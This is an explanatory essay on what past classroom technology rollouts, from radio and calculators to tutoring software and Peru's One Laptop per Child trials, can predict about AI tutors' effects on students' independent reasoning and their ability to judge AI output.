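# What past classroom technology rollouts can and cannot predict about AI tutors and independent reasoning

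## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Educational technology is the equipment and software that schools use for teaching. Over the past century, schools have adopted radio and television lessons, calculators, computers, laptops, the web, and programs that set and mark exercises, and researchers have tested many of these in controlled studies. The newest educational technology is the AI tutor, a system that runs on a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) and is designed to teach through conversation. No child has yet gone through all of school with one, so forecasts of what AI tutors will do lean heavily on what earlier technologies did. The two forecasts that matter most here are about students' independent reasoning, which means working through a problem or a claim when nobody supplies the steps or the answer, and their later ability to judge what an AI tells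 them.

### One problem, four tools

A school sells 120 tickets for a play, at 9 dollars for an adult and 5 for a child, and takes in 840 dollars. How many adults came? A student working alone might call the number of adults *a*, so the number of children is 120 − *a*, and write 9*a* + 5(120 − *a*) = 840. That reduces to 4*a* = 240, so *a* is 60. A careful student would then check that 60 adults and 60 children bring in 540 plus 300 dollars, or 840. Most beginners find turning the story into the equation the hardest part.

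A calculator does the subtraction and the division, but the student still has to set up the equation. A student who sets it up incorrectly will get a wrong answer even though the calculations are correct.

Tutoring software here means the pre-2022 programs that set exercises, give prewritten hints and adapt to the student. These programs take over more of the work. They pick the problem, mark each line and offer hints such as "write the number of children in terms of *a*". Researchers call them computer-assisted learning or, in their more elaborate form, intelligent tutoring systems. According to *Will technology transform education for the better?*, a review by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, most of the programs researchers have tested help students practise particular skills, and some also send teachers data on each student's progress. The student still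 writes the equation, unless she clicks through the hints until one gives it away.

An AI tutor composes its hints in reply to whatever the student types, instead of using prewritten ones. One example is ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) presents as a way to work through problems step by step. It might open with "What do you think the first step should be?", which Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* gives as a typical prompt. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), it reminds students who ask outright for the answer that working it out is a better way to learn. Settings that make a model give hints and questions instead of answers are called guardrails. At launch, study mode's guardrails were written instructions to the model, and OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour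 and mistakes.

So the student still writes the equation, at least when the guardrails hold, but she may not do the planning. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of AI tutors, warns that when the tutor takes over decisions and next steps, learners get fewer chances to plan and monitor their own work. A student who only answers the tutor's next question can write a correct equation without having noticed for herself that the problem needed one.

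A general chatbot answers whatever a user asks, so it will produce the equation, algebra, arithmetic and check. The same model can be used as a general chatbot or as a tutor. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Turkish high schools that gave some students a plain chat interface, GPT Base, and others GPT Tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*, GPT Tutor drew on teachers' input and guided students with hints. A student using GPT Base only has to decide whether to believe its answer. She can do that by putting 60 back into the story, if she knows that this is how to check.

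Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool, which is often sensible. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, distinguishes offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. An engineer who lets software solve the ticket equation loses nothing she needs, but a thirteen-year-old who does the same misses the practice the equation was meant to provide.

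### With the tool, without it, and about it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, gave this difference its standard vocabulary. Effects *with* a technology are what a person achieves while working in partnership with it. Effects *of* a technology are what stays with the person afterwards, without it. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, contrasts playing the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks with having a better sense of rhythm as a result. In the 1991 account, both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages. Two students may have the same correct equation in their exercise books, but if one copied it and the other asked the chatbot why the children number 120 − *a*, they are likely to retain different things.

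Test scores can record either kind of effect, which causes a good deal of confusion. A mark for coursework written with AI reflects an effect with the technology, while a mark from an exam taken without AI reflects an effect of it. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) object that a meta-analysis of 69 studies was meant to measure student learning but reported a large gain in "academic performance", which they think probably reflects success at the immediate task. They compare it with cramming, which can produce a good mark the next morning but little lasting learning.

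Unassisted performance is what a student can do once the tool is taken away. Yan and colleagues want researchers to measure it with retention tests, which cover the same material after a delay, and transfer tests, which require the same skill in a different setting. For example, a question about blending two coffees at different prices has the same structure as the ticket problem, though many students will not notice. Ordinary school exams are also unassisted, but they mostly contain the kinds of problems the class has practised. Higher exam marks are therefore evidence of better independent reasoning only to the extent that the exam required independent reasoning.

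Evaluating AI output is another separate ability. It means telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones and relying on them accordingly. Students can doubt an AI's answers and still rely on them. In a small qualitative study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared explanations from people and from an AI. They put little trust in the AI but relied on it heavily, mainly because it was easy to reach and nobody would judge them for asking. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that a questionnaire about trust is not enough to tell what students do. Students can fail at evaluation by accepting a wrong suggestion or by rejecting a right one. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes accepting wrong suggestions as a well-documented bias in people who work with automated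 advice.

Effects of the technology, meaning what students can do without it, can matter even if the AI will always be there. Salomon and colleagues raised the issue in 1991, when they asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. The best argument for caring about the individual comes from Riva and colleagues, who point out that a joint system can perform better while the human capacities needed to supervise it weaken. If spotting a bad equation takes some knowledge of equations, then even someone who cares only about the joint result has a reason to care what the student can do alone.

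### Two meanings of thinking for oneself

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs. Philosophers have used the phrase, or near relatives of it, for two rather different things.

One meaning of independent reasoning is self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the subject, quote Elizabeth Fricker's 2006 description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2007 of someone who demands proof she can assess with her own faculties and never believes anything on testimony. Neither philosopher was recommending this. There is too much for one person to find out alone, and Fricker thought that any being like us who tried to live this way would have to be paranoid, cognitively lacking or deeply incoherent.

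The other meaning is well-governed trust, which means thinking for oneself where one can and deciding on good grounds whom or what to trust where one cannot. By 2013 Zagzebski preferred to call this intellectual autonomy, which she defined as "self-direction in the acquisition or maintenance of beliefs". She holds that it can require deferring to somebody better placed. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, describes a person who judges well when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's, and who inquires accordingly because she cares about the truth. He places her between the Maverick, who insists on working everything out alone and ends up knowing very little, and the Codependent, who defers on nearly everything, including whom to defer to.

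Suppose a student wants to know whether the tree outside her school is an elm. She asks a botanist and believes the answer. By the standard of self-reliance she has failed. By the standard of well-governed trust she has done exactly what she should, provided she has reason to think that the botanist knows trees. Fricker's later chapter in the same volume defends this verdict: trust that rests on evidence of the speaker's trustworthiness leaves a person's self-government intact. Now take a student who reasons that summer must come when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and who holds to it against her textbook. She has thought for herself, and governed her beliefs badly. (The Earth is closest in January.)

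Matheson objects that Zagzebski's account treats conscientious effort as sufficient, when people can do their honest best and still trust the wrong source. A student who sincerely but mistakenly concludes that a chatbot is reliable on some topic would meet Zagzebski's standard but not Matheson's. The disagreement matters for measurement because any test that scores students on whether they accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones applies Matheson's standard.

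Trust also has a limit that matters more in schools than elsewhere. Matheson, following Zagzebski, holds that one person cannot give another understanding just by telling them something, because understanding consists in having the evidence and seeing how it supports the conclusion. A student who hears "60" from a reliable source knows how many adults came, but she does not yet understand why the answer is 60, which is what a maths lesson is meant to teach. Students therefore have a reason to work out maths answers themselves that does not apply to identifying elms.

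Some philosophers would drop or redefine the term "intellectual autonomy". Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, considers it a misleading label because the virtue consists in thinking *with* others and responding intelligently to what they say. Tanesini ties autonomy to answerability, which means responsibly forming and revising beliefs in light of one's own reasons. This suggests a fairly practical classroom test of whether students can say why they believe something.

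Tests of unassisted performance mainly provide evidence about self-reliance, and tests of evaluating AI output about well-governed trust. The same tool could plausibly raise one and lower the other. For example, an AI tutor that never gives finished answers may give a student plenty of practice at solving problems but hardly any at judging whether to trust a finished answer.

### How a trial measures an effect

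In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which students, classes or schools get the technology. If there are enough of them, the two groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and even traits nobody recorded, so researchers can attribute a later gap to the technology if it is too large to be luck. When random assignment is impossible, researchers sometimes use a regression discontinuity study, which compares students just above and just below a cutoff, such as the family income that qualifies a child for a free laptop. J-PAL's review draws on 126 studies of these two types. *Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020), the full academic version of the review, sorts the technologies into access to equipment, computer-assisted learning, online courses, and behavioural programs such as text-message reminders.

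Different trials use different tests, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a test has an average of 60 marks and an SD of 15, about two-thirds of students score between 45 and 75, and a gain of 1.5 marks is 0.1 SD. According to J-PAL, which makes the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of 0.4 SD moves the same student to the 66th. The meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise reported a gain of about 0.7 SD, which would move an average student to roughly the 76th percentile. A gain that large is one reason to ask whether students could still use the AI during the test.

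The effect of using a tool can be several times larger than the effect of being offered it. Imagine 200 students who take that same test. A trial offers an AI tutor to 100 of them, chosen at random, and 25 use it. Each user gains 6 marks, or 0.4 SD, and nobody else gains anything. The average for the whole offered group then rises by 25 × 6 ÷ 100 = 1.5 marks, or 0.1 SD. Economists call this effect of the offer the intention-to-treat effect. They divide it by the share of students who took up the offer to recover the effect of use (0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4 SD). The division works only if the offer did nothing for those who ignored it and no one in the comparison group got access to the tutor.

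Comparing the 25 users directly with the 75 non-users could mislead, because the users were not chosen at random. They may have been keener to begin with, in which case they would have scored higher anyway.

A school system that buys AI tutors is offering them to students, some of whom may not use them, so the smaller figure is usually the better guide to the effect it will see. If the system got three-quarters of students to use the tutor, the same arithmetic would give 0.3 SD, assuming the reluctant students gained as much as the volunteers did.

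### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. To estimate the cost of a new school gym, for example, a builder can look at what the last twenty gyms cost instead of adding up the price of every beam. The forecaster starts from the class average, looks at how widely the cases vary, and then adjusts for whatever makes the new case unusual. The spread matters as much as the average, and statisticians express it as a prediction interval, the range in which the next case should probably fall. It is fairly obvious which buildings belong in a class of gyms, but an AI tutor could reasonably belong to several classes whose records may differ, because it runs on a laptop, sets exercises as tutoring software does, and can do a student's work for her more completely than a calculator can. A class is also informative only about outcomes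 that somebody measured. If past trials recorded maths scores but didn't test whether students could catch a machine's mistake, they supply no average for that ability, however many trials there are.

### The waves in order

The dates mark roughly when each technology began to reach schools; most of them overlapped for decades.

- **1920s:** radio lessons, with television following in the 1950s.
- **1960s:** the first tutoring software, on large shared computers.
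- **1970s:** pocket calculators.
- **1980s:** desktop computers in classrooms.
- **1990s:** the web. J-PAL dates the take-off of classroom technology to this decade.
- **2000s:** programs that gave every pupil a laptop.
- **Late 2022:** ChatGPT, a general chatbot that students could use with or without their school's consent.
- **2025:** tutoring modes inside the general chatbots. Anthropic introduced Claude's Learning Mode in April, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step* notes, and OpenAI launched study mode on 29 July.

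## Four views of what past rollouts predict

Forecasts about AI tutors differ largely because forecasters compare them with different earlier technologies. Those who hold the small-effects view compare AI tutors with classroom technology in general and expect little to change. Those who hold the tutoring view compare them with tutoring software and expect students to learn more. On the substitution view, the calculator is the closest comparison, but an inadequate one because AI can do the reasoning, not just the arithmetic. On the no-precedent view, none of the earlier cases helps much because researchers seldom measured independent thinking.

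### The small-effects view

Larry Cuban, a historian of classrooms and former high school history teacher and school superintendent, studied film, radio, television and the first classroom computers in *Teachers and Machines* (1986). He found much the same cycle each time. Promoters predicted extraordinary changes, academic studies lent the predictions some credibility, teachers made little use of the machines, and the promoters then blamed the teachers. Thomas Edison made the best-known prediction in 1922, when he said that motion pictures would largely replace textbooks within a few years.

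Cuban attributes this to teachers' circumstances rather than stubbornness. Officials and foundations usually chose the machines, and teachers had to fit them into a crowded day for which the textbook and the chalkboard were simpler and more versatile. Teachers did change how they taught when a new tool helped with a job they already thought needed doing. *The Truth About Technology* (Cuban, 1993) extends this account to the desktop computer with the line "Computer meets classroom; classroom wins." Between 1981 and 1991, the share of American schools with computers rose from 18% to 98%, yet the students who used them did so for little more than an hour a week. Cuban traces this to a common belief that teaching is telling and learning is listening, and to the age-graded school, with its separate classrooms, short periods and year-by-year curriculum.

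Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, uses past classroom technology rollouts to forecast how new ones will go. In Stanford Digital Education's *Justin Reich on Failure to Disrupt*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation, he advises people to ask what earlier tool a new AI product most resembles, how well that tool worked, and for whom. He describes three recurring patterns. Teachers first use a new technology to do what they were already doing, so they move the same notes from chalkboard to whiteboard to projector. Students who are already well off get most of the benefit. Any improvement takes years of work by teachers and families, and it is modest because nearly everything schools try has modest effects. In an essay that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, Reich writes that he has never encountered a school system that "rapidly adopted a new digital technology and saw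 durable benefits for their students."

Put as an argument, the view runs:

1. For a century, promoters have predicted that some new technology would transform schools, and each time teaching and learning changed slowly and modestly.
2. The reasons lie in how schools work. Teachers decide what happens in class and tend to use new tools for old purposes, while the timetable and the curriculum stay put.
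3. Those reasons apply to AI tutors as they did to laptops.
4. So AI tutors will probably change what students learn, and how well they think, slowly and not by much.

Critics reject premise 3, and Reich himself supplies their best reason. He calls AI an "arrival technology". The MIT Teaching Systems Lab, which he directs, explains that schools adopt most technologies, such as laptops, through a policy choice, whereas students and teachers simply began using generative AI. "There is no procurement process," he says in Edutopia's *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* (2025). A teacher who dislikes the smartboard can leave it off, but she can't switch off the chatbot on her students' phones, so the filter that Cuban described doesn't stop students using AI at home.

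Reich suspects the effect there is bad. In MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution* (2024), he said that AI's main function in schools was doing children's homework, which was "probably not good for learning, on net." In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast episode *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), he said it was quite possible that teachers were setting millions fewer minutes of homework because they could no longer trust students to write it themselves. The episode's title gives his overall forecast.

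The exception matters more for general chatbots than for AI tutors. Schools still have to choose a dedicated AI tutor, pay for it and schedule time for it, so premise 3 remains fairly plausible for dedicated tutors. A tutoring mode inside a general chatbot is a mixed case, since any student can turn it on or off at home.

Reich's remark about school systems is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because it concerns whole countries, states and cities that adopted technology quickly. A technology that raised scores by 0.1 SD over several years would be worth having, but its effect would be hard to detect by comparing states, which differ in so many other ways.

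The view's two main sources, Cuban and Reich, both allow for gradual change. Second Breakfast's newsletter essay *The Broken Record* takes the stronger position that nothing ever changes, and declares that there will be no AI tutor revolution, just as there was no teaching machine revolution. In 1993 Cuban found the case for stasis convincing but leaned towards slow growth. He pointed out that teachers in the 1890s taught the whole class at once, while a century later elementary teachers mixed whole-class, small-group and individual work. Reich likes to quote a colleague's remark that 25 years of incremental change looks like a step change from a distance. The forecast of small effects is therefore safest over a decade or so.

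### The tutoring view

People who expect more from AI tutors know this history. Education Next's *AI Tutors* compares educators to Charlie Brown in the *Peanuts* comic strip, running again at a football that Lucy is about to pull away, and asks what makes this moment different. Tutoring researchers answer that AI tutors should be compared with one teacher working with one student, not with film and laptops.

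*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) explains why that arrangement works. A tutor sees each step of the student's work and can respond at once. Expert tutors often give a small cue, such as "what else?", instead of the correction, so that the student finds the mistake and does most of the thinking. They ask the student to explain her reasoning and step in more directly only when she is stuck. But human tutors are expensive, many get little training, and results tend to weaken as tutoring programs grow.

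Tutoring software reproduced part of this. Vanacore and colleagues describe its design as two loops. The inner loop handles marking and hints within a problem, and the outer loop picks the next problem using a running estimate of what the student has mastered, which researchers call knowledge tracing. Developers also built detectors for boredom, frustration and "gaming the system" (getting answers by guessing or by clicking through hints without thinking). Most of these programs could not hold a conversation. A few, such as AutoTutor, managed a limited one but were expensive to write.

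A language model can converse with students and write new exercises on demand. In the design that Vanacore and colleagues propose, it is built on top of older tutoring software. Suppose a student working on the ticket problem writes 9*a* + 5 × 120 = 840, which charges the child's price for all 120 people, and concludes that 26⅔ adults came. Knowledge tracing first uses her earlier work to estimate whether the error is a slip or a gap in her knowledge. If it is probably a slip, the model responds that she is close and prompts her to say what she would change. If it is probably a gap, the model prompts her to explain her steps, and her reply determines whether she gets a hint or a full worked example.

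The view's most famous advocate is Sal Khan, founder of the nonprofit Khan Academy, which introduced an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. In a TED talk that year, he predicted that AI would give every student a personal tutor and bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", citing a much-disputed 1984 study of individual tutoring. Burns (2026) argues more soberly in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that the older systems already worked and that generative AI removes some of their limits. She also argues that it makes them cheaper to build for new subjects, which matters most in countries short of teachers.

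The argument can be set out like this:

1. Students learn more when someone responds to their own work step by step, and good tutors do so in a way that leaves most of the thinking to the student.
2. Tutoring software provided part of this and raised learning.
3. AI adds much of what the software lacked, at a price schools can afford.
4. So AI tutors should raise learning, and students who get used to explaining and correcting their own work should also reason better alone.

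The second half of the conclusion needs more support than the first because it depends on the AI tutor holding back as an expert human tutor would. Vanacore and colleagues warn that language models tend to help too much, which may lead students to monitor their own thinking less.

Premise 3 is the most criticized, including by some tutoring researchers. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) reported that models did not reliably adjust their teaching to a student's errors, and concluded that they were unlikely, at that time, to match the benefits of tutoring software. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which developers have long since replaced, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But in 2026, Vanacore and colleagues still saw little evidence that generative AI alone could match high-quality tutoring, which is one reason they want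 to keep the older tutoring technology.

The other objection, which better models would not answer, is that a tutor's value lies partly in being a person. Cuban, in *Lessons Learned from Using Technology Devices to Improve Teaching and Schooling*, classes teaching with medicine and psychotherapy as a helping profession that depends on a relationship. He accepts that students can learn reading and maths skills and subject content online, but not the kinds of thinking and problem solving that involve other people. Reich similarly thinks that most of students' motivation comes from their relationships with one another and with their teachers. The maths educator Dan Meyer is blunter, declaring in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* that the whole idea of software that tutors as well as people do is dead.

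Meyer was responding to a concession by Khan. In *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a story by the education news site Chalkbeat carried by WSB-TV, Khan says Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students because they hardly used it. He compares it to a helper who sits at the back of the classroom and waits for students to come over. He says some will, but most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, adds that students are not great at asking questions.

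Khan argues in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that none of this means AI tutoring failed. The new version sits inside the practice problems and asks students to explain how they got their answers, so they no longer have to realise that they need help and work out how to ask for it. He calls the aim "cognitive onloading". He also argues that well-off families will always find tutoring for their children, so banning AI in schools would mostly hurt everyone else. Reich's pattern, in which the well-off gain most even from free tools, weighs against this argument. Khan Academy offers the product to school districts, and his note ends by inviting them to request a demo, which makes his optimism somewhat less credible. His admission that the first version disappointed is more credible because it ran against his interest.

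Khan's claim is now narrower than the one in his TED talk. He describes AI as part of the solution and says the biggest lever is investment in "the human systems". Ken Koedinger, a pioneer of tutoring software, is moving in a similar direction. According to The Hechinger Report, he is experimenting with AI that alerts remote human tutors, who can then motivate struggling students.

### The substitution view

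Philosophers and psychologists have led this discussion, and they usually begin with the calculator. *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, divides learning with a tool into three stages: the student frames the problem, the tool transforms what she enters, and she interprets the result. A calculator automates only the second stage, but a language model can handle all three, so the student can hand all the reasoning to it.

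They add two further differences between calculators and AI models. A student still has to interpret a calculator's number, but may stop at a model's polished paragraph because it looks finished. A model can also answer a good question incorrectly, whereas a calculator gives the right result if the inputs are right. The student therefore has more to check, but the fluent text makes checking feel unnecessary.

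Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, compare what people gain and lose by using different technologies. Students who used calculators risked losing some fluency in arithmetic but gained time for harder problems, which was a reasonable exchange given what schools are for. The exchange is worse with navigation systems, because they do nearly all the work of finding the way, and a new driver who always uses one may never learn to manage without it. Generative AI can take over analysis, evaluation and composition, the abilities that the time saved by calculators was supposed to develop. Kelly and Burkell also worry about uses that many schools approve of, such as asking AI for essay ideas or an explanation of a difficult concept.

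In *Offloading?*, Kirschner proposes reserving "offloading" for cases like jotting down intermediate steps on paper, where the paper stores information and the student keeps thinking. He would call asking AI to compose or infer "outsourcing", because the student then hands over the thinking itself.

Their shared argument has five steps:

1. Students get better at reasoning by practising it.
2. Earlier classroom tools took over parts of a task and left the reasoning to the student.
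3. AI can do the reasoning too.
4. Given the chance, students will often let it.
5. So the mild effects of earlier tools understate the harm that AI could do to independent reasoning.

Defenders of AI tutors reject premise 4 as applied to their products because guardrails are meant to withhold that chance. Several proponents of the view agree that design can help. Voinea and colleagues recommend study modes and prompts for students to report how confident they are in the model's answers. Kelly and Burkell would delay the use of AI for complex tasks until the later years of school, but they see promise in using AI to question students and challenge their assumptions. They object mainly to general chatbots.

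It applies to AI tutors indirectly, because the two are usually on the same laptop, and a tutor's guardrails affect only the students who keep using it. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo early, told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating, partly because it would not give away the answer. She sees more students using AI to find answers than to learn.

The calculator complicates premise 2. Kirschner lists it among tools that leave the thinking to the user, but then uses it as an example of outsourcing, saying that people who rely on calculators lose fluency in arithmetic. Kelly and Burkell note that empirical evidence for such a loss is lacking, and that students typically learn arithmetic by hand before they are allowed to use a calculator. If that is why calculators did little damage, it matters whether students learn a skill before they get the tool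 for it, and an AI that can reason might be safe enough for students who have already learned to reason. Tutoring software complicates the premise too, since students could get the reasoning by gaming its hints.

### The no-precedent view

Few people hold this as their main view, but people who hold one of the other views make parts of the argument when they admit what nobody knows. Cuban, for instance, observed in 1986 that the early researchers on classroom television were preoccupied with standardised tests. They compared how much information students learned from televised and ordinary lessons, and found no substantial difference. That result is compatible with television having made students more critical, more passive or neither. Cuban also quotes John Dewey, who thought that perhaps the greatest mistake in education was to suppose that people learn only what they are studying at the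 time.

Reich calls the wider difficulty "the trap of routine assessment". Tests that schools can run cheaply on large numbers of students measure routine tasks well but unstructured problem solving badly. Even for ordinary learning, the evidence is incomplete. Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls as we begin using AI*, which concentrates on low- and middle-income countries, reports that earlier research found very little evidence to help decide whether a particular product was worth using more widely.

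Direct evidence about AI is growing but does not yet fill the gap. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026) counted 52 papers that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. It cautioned against generalising from these papers to American schools as a whole.

Assembled, the argument goes:

1. Past cases support a forecast only about outcomes that somebody measured.
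2. Trials of classroom technology mostly measured subject knowledge. They seldom measured independent reasoning, and hardly ever tested whether students could judge a machine's answer.
3. Scores on subject tests cannot stand in for those abilities.
4. So the trials give little reason for either comfort or alarm about them.

The third premise is the one to challenge, and Reich again provides the grounds. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity interview, he gives two accounts of what using AI well requires. In one, working with AI is a difficult skill in itself, and students need years of supervised practice. In the other, getting output from AI is easy, and using it well depends on telling good answers from bad ones, which mostly requires knowing the subject. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about plumbing needs to know about plumbing to judge the answer. Reich says there is not yet enough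 scientific evidence to know which account is correct.

If the second story is right, the old trials measured something close to the ability now in question, because a program that taught students more algebra will also have made them better at spotting bad algebra. If the first is right, the trials missed that ability almost entirely, though past rollouts could still help predict some other outcomes. Brookings allows that AI may be "categorically different" from earlier digital technologies but still thinks some consequences are predictable, such as how results depend on whether anyone uses the tool and has the capacity to use it well. Past rollouts left plenty of evidence about that.

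### Where the views overlap, and where they part

These positions overlap. Reich expects small effects from what schools do with AI, worries about substitution in homework, and says "we don't know" when asked what schools should now prepare students for. Voinea and colleagues argue for the substitution view but also spend several pages on how to design a model that behaves more like a tutor.

All four views could be right about the same school. In a hypothetical school, 100 students get an AI system with a tutoring mode and an ordinary chat mode. Sixty barely open it, and their results do not change. Twenty-five use it to work through their mistakes and gain 0.3 SD on an unassisted maths exam. Fifteen use it to finish their homework and lose 0.3 SD. The average change is (25 × 0.3 − 15 × 0.3) ÷ 100, or 0.03 SD, which is too small for a study of that size to detect. The small-effects view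 fits the average, the tutoring view fits the 25 and the substitution view fits the 15. The exam did not test whether students could catch a wrong answer from a machine, so the no-precedent view is also right about that ability.

With these invented numbers, the dispute is largely about how many students fall into each group, which schools and designers can change. Khan's redesign is meant to move some of the sixty students into the group of twenty-five, while an easier chatbot might move them into the group of fifteen. Some disagreements are harder to resolve. If most students regularly hand over their reasoning and lose the skill as a result, the average effect will not stay small. And whatever the product is called, a student either did the reasoning on a given problem or did not.

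None of the four arguments requires laptops, internet connections or broadcasts to have taught students much by themselves. Their record gives a baseline from which to judge anything more ambitious. Beyond it, the views part on six questions:

1. **How much did tutoring software teach, and what has AI added?** Khan and the tutoring researchers need a good answer to both halves. Someone who expects small effects can accept the first half and doubt the second.
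2. **Do students use help to think, or to avoid thinking?** The tutoring and substitution views make opposite bets on this, and the answer may depend on the student and on the design of the tool.
3. **What can students do alone after a tool has helped them?** Lasting gains would count against the substitution view. Students who ended up behind classmates who never had the tool would count heavily in its favour.
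4. **Has classroom technology taught thinking that carried over to different kinds of problem?** Without such transfer, an AI tutor for algebra would improve algebra and little else.
5. **Do students learn to check what a machine tells them?** Schools have tried to teach something similar before, and Reich, who taught web searching himself, says they spent nearly two decades on methods that did not work.
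6. **How well do school trials predict later rollouts?** If results usually shrink once a program leaves the researchers' care, even a string of successful AI tutor trials would leave the small-effects view standing.

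## What laptops, internet access and broadcasts changed

Several randomised trials have tested handing out technology in schools without changing anything else. Brookings (2020) concluded from them that hardware alone had done little for learning and had sometimes distracted students from their schoolwork. But most such trials last about a school year, and few test anything beyond school subjects. The main exception is a trial of a laptop program in rural Peru, which ran longer and tested more than school subjects.

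### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) began in 2005, when a team at the MIT Media Lab announced a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor regions. People called it the "100 dollar laptop", though governments paid about 200 dollars. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) quotes the OLPC Foundation's promise of "collaborative, joyful, self-empowered learning" and notes that the foundation's website gave teachers little guidance on using the laptops in lessons. Peru handed out about 900,000 laptops, more than any other country. Each came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, puzzles, music software and three programming environments. Hardly any of the schools in the trials had internet access.

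Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, used ten years of government records to follow 531 rural primary schools. A lottery had assigned 296 schools to the laptop program and 235 to a comparison group. The program schools had one laptop per student by the end of 2009. The comparison schools had almost none until 2011, when the government began sending them some. By 2019 they had 0.4 per student, which reduced the difference between the two groups but did not eliminate it.

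The main outcome was the national second-grade exam. An earlier version of the paper, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues' *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), pools the exams from 2009 to 2016 and rules out, with 95% confidence, gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. Even a gain of 0.05 SD would move an average student only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The results also did not improve over the years. Each class of second graders had used the laptops for only about two years, so a rising trend would have meant that the schools were getting better at teaching with them.

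The researchers also followed individual students as they grew up. In the published version, the laptops had no significant effect on exam results in secondary school, on completing primary or secondary school, or on enrolling in university. The 2024 version had put more weight on signs that students were finishing school late. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Cato Institute, puts the fall in on-time primary completion at 2.1 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. There is somewhat better evidence that the share of children promoted to the next grade each year was lower in laptop schools, by about 1 percentage point.

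In 2013 the team visited 140 of the schools to find out what had changed. Students in the laptop schools scored 0.4 SD higher on a test of using that particular laptop. They were perhaps slightly better with an ordinary computer and no better with the internet. The team also gave them three tests of general cognitive skill:

- **Raven's matrices**, in which the student picks the figure that completes a pattern, as a measure of abstract reasoning;
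- **a verbal fluency test**, in which she writes as many words as she can that begin with a given letter;
- **a coding test**, in which she matches digits to symbols against the clock.

On an index of the three, the laptops made no significant difference.

Earlier results had been more hopeful. Cristia and colleagues had tested children in 319 other Peruvian schools, also chosen by lottery, after 15 months with the laptops. They found no gain in maths and language (0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way). But on the same three cognitive tests, the laptop group was ahead by 0.09 to 0.13 SD, roughly five months of normal development. If laptops had no effect, chance would produce an average gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The journal version of the study, *Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), called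 the evidence on cognitive skills "inconclusive".

The later trial makes luck a more likely explanation for the first trial's results. The clearest gain in the first trial was on Raven's matrices. Four years into the second, the gain on that test was small and not statistically significant, and the only hint of an effect was in verbal fluency. A real improvement in abstract reasoning should have appeared on the same test both times. Still, a small benefit remains possible, because the comparison schools had some laptops by 2013 and 140 schools is not a large sample.

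The laptops seem to have had little effect because they changed little about how teachers taught or children studied. Teachers in the program were supposed to get 40 hours of training, and many got some, but their digital skills did not improve. They reported using computers in class for about 4.5 hours a week, against 3.7 in the comparison schools. In the earlier trial, laptop logs showed that much of the use was word processing, calculation, games, music and recording. Children did not spend more time on homework or read more, although the laptops held 200 books and only about a quarter of the comparison students had more than five at home. The Peruvian trials are therefore good evidence about the effects of access to a laptop, but rather weak evidence about what a teacher could achieve by building lessons around one.

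### Computers at home

Home computers are a closer comparison for a chatbot on a phone than school computers are, because no teacher decides how a child uses them. Romania's government gave low-income families vouchers for a computer. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2011) compared families on either side of the voucher cutoff, using a regression discontinuity design rather than a randomised trial. Children whose families qualified got lower school grades but higher scores on Raven's matrices. According to J-PAL, few used the computer for homework and most played games.

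If both effects are real, a computer can make a child worse at school but better at abstract puzzles, and a study that measured only grades would miss the improvement. Perhaps the games gave children practice at spotting patterns, which Raven's matrices measure. The Peruvian trials used the same test and give this idea little support.

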